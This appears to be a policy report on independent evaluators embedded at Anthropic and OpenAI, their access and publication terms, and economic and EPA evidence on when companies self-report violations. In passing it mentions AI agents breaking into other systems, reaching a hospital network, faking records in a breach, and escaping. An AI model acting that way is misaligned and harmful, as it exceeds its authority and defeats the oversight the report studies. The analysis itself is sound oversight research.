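| Access | Company equipment, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected released and unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
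| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | No published terms |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
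| May the evaluator comment on redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, details of model architecture and material under lawyer-client privilege among the categories Anthropic can redact. The exception for privileged material is normal, but it could matter a lot after an incident, because if a company's lawyers run the investigation, much of the written analysis may become privileged, even though the underlying facts do not. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

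OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because regulators have few other sources of information about them. Under these terms, if Transluce had discovered in the spring how the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack tended to behave, it could have warned OpenAI but not the public.

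METR and Goodfire are OpenAI's other two evaluators. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

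Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group that helped expose the wiki incident, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

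### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can disclose with this kind of access, and how much a company can withhold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup.

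Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had started two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied.

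A public conclusion is hard for others to check without the evidence behind it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry, had argued against relying on opaque judgment. She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Under those conditions, an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment.

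METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

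A regulator would struggle to get this kind of candid detail from a company's filings, but disclosing it carries some legal risk. An official could use METR's comparison to argue that Anthropic's public report was misleading, and wouldn't otherwise have known about the doubts expressed in the private version. The case would be weak, since the public wording matched the company's central estimate and the state laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

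MPR News noted that the report also raised concern about AI that builds its own successors, and that some people had called for new regulation of the practice. A developer that discloses evidence of risks to an outside evaluator can therefore avoid a fine but still face stricter rules.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who can tell them which records to ask for. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

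The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document that company policy forbids sharing. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the policies and the messages. The effect on colleagues may be much the same either way. An engineer who wonders whether to mention an odd test result to an evaluator now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved contact with an evaluator. The engineer will probably check with a manager first or say nothing. This is a guess, since nobody has measured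 whether OpenAI's staff have become less open.

OpenAI's November terms could reduce the uncertainty by clarifying who may talk to evaluators, but they also give the company a lot of control over what evaluators can publish from those conversations. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could publish that. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule fairly protects OpenAI from rumor, but it works badly for problems that only employees know about.

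### Independence and secrecy

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access.

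Other critics suspect evaluators of being too alarmed about AI, rather than too friendly to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk.

Developers also have to worry about leaks. METR is an attractive target because it is a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several rival developers. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither group got anything sensitive and published both cases as near misses.

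### How findings reach regulators and courts

It's unclear whether either company's evaluators are allowed or required to report findings to a regulator. In his September pledge, Amodei said that embedded evaluators would "report incidents", but didn't say to whom. Transluce's published terms are the most detailed, and they don't mention any government body. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get Transluce's unredacted findings.

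An evaluator that finds a critical safety incident doesn't have to tell the state, because the state laws put the duty to report on developers. The developer must report the incident once it learns of it from the evaluator, and from January, learning of it this way could start the 72-hour clock in New York and Illinois. A regulator may have to wait for the evaluator's published report to learn of near misses and worrying test results below the threshold. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, so the company can ask for a delay. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also means officials may hear about a problem only after the company has dealt with it.

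Once a report is public, anyone can use it, including the company. OpenAI cited the independent reports on the Hugging Face breach when it responded to California's lawsuit. But the reports' evidence of faked records makes it easier to argue that the breach was reportable under SB 53.

The private versions create a further risk, because they contain what the company thought too sensitive to publish. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a defendant in the California case. The board will then find it hard to claim that it didn't know about a problem described in the findings. A court could order OpenAI to produce them even if its contract with Transluce keeps them from the public.

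## Economic models of when reporting pays

A developer with bad news about its AI models has to weigh the consequences of reporting it against those of staying silent. Economists have modeled this choice since the 1990s, mostly for polluters, manufacturers and lawbreaking employees, and have since tested some of the predictions on real companies and in laboratory experiments. None of the economic models below is about AI, but they can be used to work out which changes in the law would leave a developer better off reporting than staying silent, and for which kinds of evidence.

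### The basic comparison

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) set out the standard model. It started from an older idea about law enforcement. Checking everyone is expensive, so an authority checks only some people and makes up for it with a higher penalty. If it catches a violator with probability p and imposes a penalty s, violators pay p × s on average, and people break the law only if they gain at least that much.

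Kaplow and Shavell then let violators confess and pay a smaller penalty, r, for certain. Somebody who cares only about the average cost will confess when

r ≤ p × s

A reduced penalty for violators who report themselves need not weaken deterrence. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. If the authority charges 10 to those who confess, violators pay 10 on average whether they confess or not, so breaking the law is no more attractive than before. The authority also spends less, because it no longer has to hunt for the people who have confessed.

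The same arithmetic gives the size of the discount, s × (1 − p). The less likely the authority is to find out on its own, the bigger the discount has to be. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to suspects who confess to the police, arguing that the reduction should be larger when the police have less evidence. By this logic, Anthropic should get much more credit for its July disclosure than OpenAI, because Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, while Hugging Face was already close to identifying OpenAI. A near miss that nobody outside the company could discover should carry almost no penalty when the company reports it.

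Kaplow and Shavell also found that, when violations differ in seriousness, the authority should most often check those who report nothing, less often those who admit to something minor, and never those who admit to the worst violations, since they have nothing left to hide. Arnold and Llerena fear that AI companies that volunteer information will instead attract more scrutiny than those that don't. If a regulator spends its limited staff time following up the reports it receives, it checks silent companies less, which makes staying silent less risky for them.

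Confessing also benefits companies that dislike risk, because it replaces an uncertain penalty with a known one. Current AI laws don't offer this benefit. A developer that reports to the European Commission may hear nothing more or may face a very large fine, so the penalty is uncertain whether or not it reports.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the EU's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover allows a fine of up to €600 million. During a test, its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody outside the developer knows yet. The developer puts the chance of discovery at 10 percent and expects the full fine if discovered, so staying silent has an expected cost of €60 million.

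If the developer reports, its lawyers expect some credit for candor, though the Commission has promised none. The lawyers estimate a 50 percent chance of a €200 million fine, which makes the expected cost of reporting €100 million, so the developer stays silent.

The Commission could make reporting pay in either of two ways. It could cap the fine for companies that report at €50 million, which would cut the average cost of reporting to €25 million. Or it could raise the cost of silence to €150 million by increasing the chance of discovery to 25 percent, for example with more inspectors or better channels for whistleblowers.

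The two changes have opposite effects on deterrence, though. Originally, the developer could expect an incident like this to cost it €60 million. Under the cap it expects to pay only €25 million, so it has less reason to prevent the next one. A cap just below €120 million would have been enough to induce reporting, since half of that is just under €60 million. With better detection and no cap, the developer reports and expects to pay €100 million, so it has more reason to prevent incidents. To keep deterrence the same, the regulator must set the discount fairly precisely, which requires a good idea of how likely the company thinks discovery is.

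If the hacked company and its customers will also sue for €80 million once the incident comes to light, whether through a report or through discovery, reporting costs €105 million with the cap. The expected cost of silence is €68 million if the chance of discovery is 10 percent and €170 million if it is 25 percent.

| Average cost in € million | Reporting | Silence, 10% discovery | Silence, 25% discovery |
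|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no private claims | 100 | 60 | 150 |
| Cap, no private claims | 25 | 60 | 150 |
| No cap, private claims | 180 | 68 | 170 |
| Cap, private claims | 105 | 68 | 170 |
| No fine for reporters, private claims | 80 | 68 | 170 |

When developers also face private claims, reporting pays only with both the cap and better detection. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, even complete immunity from fines isn't enough, because reporting makes a lawsuit nearly certain and the claims alone cost more than staying silent.

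If L stands for the losses that the regulator can't waive, reporting pays only when the average fine after a report is no more than

p × s − (1 − p) × L

With a 10 percent chance of discovery, this comes to minus €12 million, so the developer would break even only if the Commission paid it €12 million. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, thought rewards of this kind implausible for companies, partly because a company could encourage misconduct, profit from it, and then collect a reward for reporting it.

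Under the American state laws, a developer that conceals a first incident and has a 10 percent chance of being discovered faces an expected fine of at most $100,000. Concealing the incident is therefore cheaper than reporting it if the report would lead to even modest private claims.

### Early repair

In the basic model, a report saves the authority some work but does not reduce the damage. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) adds the benefits of cleanup. A company cleans up an unreported spill only if the authority catches it. Reporting removes this reason to wait, so self-reporting is worth more when early cleanup prevents further harm.

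A developer can usually repair its own test environment without telling anybody, but it can't replace another company's stolen passwords or fix the same faulty setup at a rival that shares its supplier. If a quick warning in the example lets the hacked company limit the damage, and the claims fall from €80 million to €30 million, reporting with the cap costs €55 million. That is cheaper than silence even at a 10 percent chance of discovery.

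However, much of that saving comes from telling the victim, not the regulator. Telling the regulator helps most when the people who need the warning are other developers, whom the company may not want to help, or victims the company hasn't identified. In those cases, it may be worth setting a lower penalty for companies that report than Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies, even at some loss of deterrence, because the warning prevents harm.

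### Penalties for looking

In Kaplow and Shavell's main model, people know what they have done, but whether a company knows what it has done often depends on how hard it looks. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) examines companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring employees deters some crimes, but it also produces evidence of those that still happen, which the authorities can use against the company.

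Suppose that without monitoring, a company's employees commit ten violations a year and the authority discovers 10 percent of them, so the company pays fines for one on average. With monitoring, employees commit only six, but the company's records help the authority discover 30 percent, so the company pays for 1.8 on average. Monitoring prevents four violations but raises the company's fines by 80 percent. Doubling the fine per violation would make monitoring even less attractive to the company.

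Arlen and Kraakman built on this argument. They concluded that strict liability, under which a company pays for every violation however careful it was, is good at getting companies to prevent misconduct but bad at getting them to monitor, investigate and report it, since all three raise the company's own chance of punishment. A company that pays only if it neglected those duties has a better reason to carry them out. But once it has done so, it pays nothing for any harm that still occurs, so it may take on too much risky business.

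The solution they thought most widely applicable combines the two. Penalties start high and drop substantially, but not to zero, for a company that monitors, investigates and reports. The remaining penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each incident causes €5 million of harm and the authority detects one in four, a company that did all three still pays €20 million for each detected incident. On average, it pays €5 million per incident, which equals the harm it causes.

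This is a good argument against full immunity for AI developers. A developer that could escape all liability by reporting promptly would have too little reason to ask whether a dangerous test was worth running. The argument is weaker for test results and near misses, where there is little or no harm to compensate.

Lower penalties for companies that report violations also make their threats to employees more believable. Managers may threaten to investigate every violation and report the results to the authorities, but following through is expensive once a violation has happened. Employees who understand this won't take the threat seriously. If reporting sharply reduces the penalty, managers gain by following through.

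*Organizational Misconduct* raises a serious objection to rewarding companies for their internal controls. Courts and agencies can't tell whether the controls work, so companies set up cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. AI regulators would struggle to avoid this, because there are few settled ways to measure how well a developer monitors its AI agents. A long safety framework and a weekly committee meeting could earn the same credit as serious testing. The objection is weaker when companies get credit for reporting a specific incident, since a regulator can check whether the incident happened and when the company disclosed it.

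### Fines that reward self-audits

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyzes the same problem for companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law. In its model, a company doesn't know what harm it is causing until it pays for an audit. It can then fix any problem it finds or leave it. The audit creates records, so the regulator is more likely to learn about any problem the company hasn't fixed.

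Suppose, with invented figures, that a problem causes €60 million of harm, and that the regulator has a 30 percent chance of discovering it if the company has audited itself and a 15 percent chance if it hasn't. To make a company that has found the problem take the harm fully into account, the regulator has to set the fine at €200 million, which makes the expected fine €60 million. But a company that hasn't audited itself then faces an expected fine of only €30 million.

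Companies therefore audit too little, for two reasons. First, an audit doubles the average fine for any problem that proves too expensive to fix. Second, a company that fixes a problem avoids an average fine of €30 million but prevents €60 million of harm. Public complaints about self-audits had focused on the first reason, the added risk of getting caught, but Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that the second matters too.

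In this model, the ideal remedy is a fine that depends on whether the company audited itself. In the example, the fine would be €200 million for a company that had and €400 million for one that hadn't. Both would then face an expected fine of €60 million, so an audit would no longer increase that amount.

A regulator usually can't observe how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed three substitutes:

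- **How the regulator found out.** If a company's own audit documents led the regulator to the problem, the company had probably looked for it, so the fine should be lower.
- **Whether the company disclosed the problem.** A company can report only what it has found, so a discount for disclosure is also a discount for looking.
- **Whether the company would have fixed the problem if it had known.** If the repair was cheap compared with the harm and the company hadn't made it, the company probably never looked, so the fine should be higher.

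They illustrate the effect of audit documents with numbers. The regulator catches 30 percent of the companies that audited themselves and 15 percent of those that didn't. Revealing documents play a part in 70 percent of the cases against companies with audits and 20 percent of the cases against companies without. A fine of one and a third times the harm when documents were involved, and eight times the harm when they weren't, makes the average fine equal to the harm for both types of company. (The paper prints "one-third", but the sums only work with one and a third.)

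This would reverse the role of the company's own safety research in the California case against OpenAI. Some of Bonta's evidence came from that research, and Pfaff and Sanchirico would treat this as a reason to lower the penalty.

The higher fine for faults that are cheap to repair fits some AI incidents well. Anthropic would surely have fixed the accidental internet connection in its tests earlier if it had checked for one. Under this proposal, a developer that had the same fault and never checked for it would pay a higher fine. The Justice Department's memo on willful blindness takes a similar approach, but it covers only companies that deliberately avoid finding out.

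Disclosure is the easiest of the three to observe, but Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies may report minor problems to distract the regulator from serious ones. A developer could file a dozen reports about agents that broke minor rules and not report an agent that got into a hospital's network. Kaplow and Shavell's rule of checking those who admit only minor violations partly addresses this, if the regulator has enough staff to do the checks.

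### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows how the drop in testing that Kolt and colleagues feared can happen even when companies obey the law. In its model, each company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. When disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes good results and hides bad ones. A mandatory rule makes it publish both, so it has less reason to pay for a test.

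A simplified, invented example shows how a duty to publish can discourage testing. A test costs €10 million. It has an 80 percent chance of a good result, which brings in €20 million of extra profit when published, and a 20 percent chance of a bad result, which costs the company €60 million when published. Before paying for the test, a company that can hide a bad result expects to gain €16 million, so it runs the test. A company that has to publish must subtract an expected loss of €12 million from a bad result. The remaining €4 million is less than the test costs, so it doesn't run the test.

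Polinsky and Shavell explain why customers' suspicion of silent companies doesn't necessarily force every company to disclose. Some companies are silent because they never tested, and customers can't tell them apart from companies that are hiding bad results, which benefit from the confusion. The silence of Google, Meta and xAI about incidents in 2026 is just as hard to interpret.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Their argument for voluntary disclosure doesn't transfer well to AI regulators. It depends on companies running more tests and publishing more good results, which help customers decide what to buy. A regulator mostly needs the bad results, which companies in the model never share when disclosure is voluntary. The best argument for voluntary disclosure in AI is that a developer that tests more can fix more, even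 if it tells nobody.

In the model, a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could fully control how much companies test, because companies couldn't respond by testing less. The EU's standards for evaluations come closer to such control than the state laws do. But Polinsky and Shavell note that regulators know too little to control testing well. For example, US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. AI regulators face a harder version of this problem because the dangerous behaviors keep changing.

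Their results also depend on who pays for the harm. If companies always compensate customers in full, customers don't need to know the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. This result doesn't apply well to AI, because many of the likely victims are not the developer's customers and no company could pay for the worst harms.

### The commitment problem

All of these schemes assume that the regulator will keep its promise. But its incentives change once it holds a report. It offered leniency to get information that it couldn't get otherwise, and now it has that information, including proof of a violation, and could impose a much larger fine. If it is lenient, it forgoes the extra money and may anger the public, while the benefit of other companies continuing to report comes later and is hard to see. Companies can foresee this, so they may not report even when the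 promise is generous and the officials who made it are sincere.

Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of the brewer Coors, which carried out an expensive review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state's health department used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the department would never have known about the violations without the company's review. The fines may have been legally justified, but they gave any other Colorado company considering a similar review a good reason not to do it.

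In the €20 billion example, without private claims, the cap reduces the average cost of reporting to €25 million, compared with €60 million for silence. But the developer will stay silent if it thinks there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the Commission will abandon the cap and impose the full €600 million. That threshold rises to about 22 percent if the chance of discovery is 25 percent instead of 10. A regulator whose promises are unreliable therefore needs to be better at detecting what developers don't report.

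Some current arrangements make the temptation worse. Illinois sends the penalties to the same office that receives the reports, and the reported federal leniency ends after 12 months.

A regulator might keep its promises to protect its reputation. There are few frontier developers, and they would all notice if it punished a company after promising not to. This incentive is strongest when reports are frequent, because the regulator then loses more by breaking its word. But serious AI incidents may be so rare, and officials' time in office so short, that officials care more about the current scandal than the next report. Legislators can also take the choice away from officials by writing protections into law. By 2000, 21 US states, including Colorado, had given some legal protection to information from self-audits.

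The regulator also has to carry out its threat to inspect companies that report nothing. If every company with something to report does so, the regulator will find little in these inspections and will be tempted to cancel them to save money. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the readiness it must maintain to that of a peacetime military. If the regulator lets its ability to inspect decline, companies can stay silent more safely and may stop reporting, which the regulator could easily mistake for a sign that there is less to report.

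### Where the models fit AI badly

Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that people may not report because they don't know they have broken the law, as when a company doesn't realize a chemical it uses is regulated. This problem is much larger in AI, as the break-in that Anthropic overlooked for months and the uncertainty over SB 53's threshold both showed. The models of Arlen and of Pfaff and Sanchirico, in which companies have to find a problem before they can report it, fit AI developers better.

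Vague definitions can also lead regulators to punish the wrong companies. Kaplow and Shavell found that self-reporting becomes even more useful by comparison when the authority makes mistakes. But in their model everyone who is guilty confesses, so the authority punishes only innocent people for staying silent. A developer that decides in good faith that an event falls below the threshold in SB 53 could likewise be punished for not reporting it. It might protect itself by reporting everything, which would make the serious cases hard to find unless the regulator had plenty of staff.

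The models also need a figure for harm, since the penalty is supposed to reflect it, but a near miss hasn't caused any. Kaplow and Shavell deal with risky acts by having people report the harm once it occurs, which would leave out near misses. If the penalty instead depended on what might have happened, a developer could owe an enormous sum for an event in which nobody was hurt. The developer's lawyers and the regulator could also disagree about that sum by a factor of a thousand, because nobody has good statistics on how often an escaped agent causes a disaster.

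Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority can impose a penalty at least as large as the harm, though they note that their main results don't depend on this. The maximum fine per violation under SB 53 is less than a thousandth of the property damage that the act counts as catastrophic. Self-reporting can still make enforcement cheaper when fines are this low, but neither a reporting scheme nor ordinary enforcement will do much to deter the most dangerous conduct.

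The chance of discovery is also uncertain, and it is much higher for agents' posts on a public wiki than for a bad result from an internal test. A single discount for all reports would therefore be too large for incidents that outsiders are about to expose and too small for evidence that only the company has. The basic model also leaves out developers' ability to change the chance of discovery, for instance by keeping fewer logs.

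Arlen and Kraakman's "agents" are managers and employees, whom the threat of prosecution can deter. An AI agent can't be fined or sent to prison, so one reason for reporting misconduct to the authorities doesn't apply. Monitoring can still stop an AI agent before it does damage, and a report can still warn others whose agents might do the same thing.

The assumption of a single regulator is probably the most serious weakness of these models. In them, the authority that offers the discount also controls the punishment. An AI developer may soon have to report one incident to three states and the European Commission, and none of them can bind the others, federal prosecutors or private claimants. In the worked example's formula, every penalty that the other authorities might impose becomes part of L. If one authority caps its penalty at €50 million but two others can each impose €100 million,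 the developer still faces up to €200 million in penalties outside the cap. The authorities could solve this by agreeing on a joint discount, but each would then have to give up cases that it might want to bring.

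## Statistical studies and laboratory experiments on self-reporting

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations, so researchers have years of real decisions to study. Cartel members face a similar choice, because the first to confess can escape the fine. Economists have also recreated such choices in laboratory experiments with students and small sums of money. This evidence can show whether people respond to leniency as the economic models predict, although none of it is about AI.

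### The EPA's Audit Policy

The lower penalties come from the EPA's Audit Policy. The EPA's summary from January 2021 lists nine conditions for the full benefit:

- The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
- No law required the monitoring, sampling or audit that revealed it.
- The company reported it in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, either alone or through a tip.
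- It corrected the violation and repaired any damage, usually within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- The facility had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the violation wasn't part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and didn't breach an order or consent agreement.
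- The company cooperated with the EPA.

The 21 days start when any employee has a reasonable basis to believe that a violation has or may have happened. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by waiting for its lawyers to reach a conclusion.

A civil penalty under these laws has two parts. One depends on the gravity of the violation, and the other recovers what the company saved by breaking the law. The EPA waives the whole gravity part for a company that meets all nine conditions, and 75 percent of it for a company that found the violation by chance but meets the other eight. It can still collect the savings. Suppose a factory skips $40,000 worth of required tests and the gravity part would be $100,000. The factory pays $40,000 if its own audit reveals the omission, but $65,000 if a manager discovers it by chance. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) explains that companies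 gain nothing by skipping the tests on purpose and then confessing, because the EPA collects the savings.

The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the relevant conditions, and not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations. The policy does not cover private lawsuits.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA guidance quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. The EPA refused relief fewer than a dozen times because of serious harm or danger. In one of those cases people had to evacuate the surrounding area, and in another an employee died. From this record, a company's lawyers can judge fairly well how officials read a vague condition. The record may also make the EPA look more generous than it is, since companies with a serious accident may have expected a refusal and not applied.

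### Who reports, and what they report

Most companies don't use the policy in a given year. Stafford counted 1,158 facilities that disclosed a violation in 2001, about one in every 1,000 that the EPA regulated.

Companies that used the EPA's self-disclosure policy mostly reported minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico followed their theoretical work with a study of every case filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999. According to Stafford, more than 90 percent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or recordkeeping, and they were minor compared with those the EPA's own inspectors found. The policy's design may partly explain this, because the EPA still collects any money a company saved by breaking the rules. The discount is therefore worth most for violations that saved the company little, such as a late form. The pattern also fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's earlier warning that minor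 reports could be a distraction.

Researchers disagree about whether companies report more when they expect an inspection. *Turning Themselves In*, an early version of Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), uses a large dataset they built on the policy. It reports that facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had visited recently, if an authority had taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Stafford found a similar pattern among hazardous-waste facilities. Those inspected many times over five years were more likely to disclose, and those never inspected in that period were less likely.

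*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement led companies to report. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had broken environmental law in the same period but hadn't used the policy.

The choice of comparison group may account for much of the disagreement. The second group consisted of companies whose violations had come to light without the policy, in many cases presumably because inspectors had visited. If inspections push some companies to confess and catch others before they do, both groups will have been inspected often, and comparing them will show little effect. The studies that did find an effect have a different weakness, because inspectors tend to visit facilities with more problems, which also have more to confess. On balance, the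 evidence suggests that a real chance of discovery encourages reporting, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### How regulators treat companies that report

Stafford examined whether regulators rewarded disclosure with fewer inspections as well as lower fines. She estimated how disclosing a violation in 2001 changed a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002, using data on about 631,000 hazardous-waste facilities, 325 of which had disclosed. The table gives her estimates for a typical facility in each group. A "poor record" means at least one detected violation in the previous five years.

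| Facilities | Number | Chance of inspection without disclosure | Chance after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 630,862 | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| Good record | 601,702 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| Poor record | 29,160 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Disclosure cut the chance of an inspection by an average of four-fifths across all facilities. This is a large reward, especially for facilities with a poor record. The result is encouraging for AI developers, who might otherwise expect a report to attract more scrutiny. It also fits Kaplow and Shavell's advice on inspections.

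The precise figures are somewhat uncertain because only 325 facilities disclosed. Facilities that disclose also differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. To account for this, Stafford used state laws that waive penalties for companies that report themselves, which should affect disclosure without directly affecting inspections. This method assumes that those states don't inspect less for other reasons, and she found no sign that they did. But when she looked only at the roughly 35,000 facilities that produced the most waste, which are probably the best comparison for large AI companies, the laws no longer had a clear effect on disclosure. The estimated drop in inspections was still large but only weakly statistically significant.

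Stafford warns that a company could abuse such a large reward by disclosing something trivial and using the resulting "enforcement holiday" to commit worse violations. She didn't consider this urgent in 2001, because few facilities disclosed and inspectors had ignored almost 90 percent of facilities for five years anyway.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that disclosed violations deserved the relief they received. They too found that regulators moved inspections and enforcement away from these companies. Companies that disclosed and committed to policing themselves then complied better and improved their environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the relief seemed justified. But their study can't fully separate the effect of disclosing from differences between companies that disclose and those that don't. For example,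 a new manager who takes pollution seriously might both report old violations and prevent new ones, and the facility would have improved even without the policy.

In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found that disclosing facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution and received less official scrutiny, but they found neither effect among those with worse records. This conflicts with Stafford's finding that facilities with poor records got the most relief from inspections. If she is right about inspections and they are right about pollution, regulators reduced inspections most in the group where disclosure was not linked to fewer abnormal releases.

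Short later studied hundreds of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. According to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she found that companies that promise to police themselves comply better only under certain conditions, and that monitoring them works better than warning them. A regulator that rewards a company's honesty by ending inspections may therefore remove one of the company's reasons to keep its promises.

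### State laws on privilege and immunity

Industry thought the EPA's policy didn't go far enough, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, and many states passed stronger laws that provide audit privilege, immunity, or both. Audit privilege keeps information from a company's audit out of court and regulatory proceedings. Immunity waives civil penalties for violations a company reports itself. Researchers could compare the two protections because a state can have one without the other.

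Immunity seems to encourage disclosure more than privilege does. In Stafford's data, a state immunity law roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, from about 0.02 to 0.04 percent, while privilege had no significant effect. In *Turning Themselves In*, Short and Toffel likewise found some evidence that immunity increases disclosure and none that privilege does.

These results suggest that a rule against using a company's documents as evidence won't by itself produce many reports. Privilege makes an audit less legally risky for a company, but the company can still fix any problem it finds and tell nobody. The fix would be good for the environment, but a study that counts disclosures would miss it. An earlier study by Stafford (2005) looked at compliance instead. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005)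 reports that Stafford found the EPA's policy and the state policies had improved compliance among hazardous-waste facilities.

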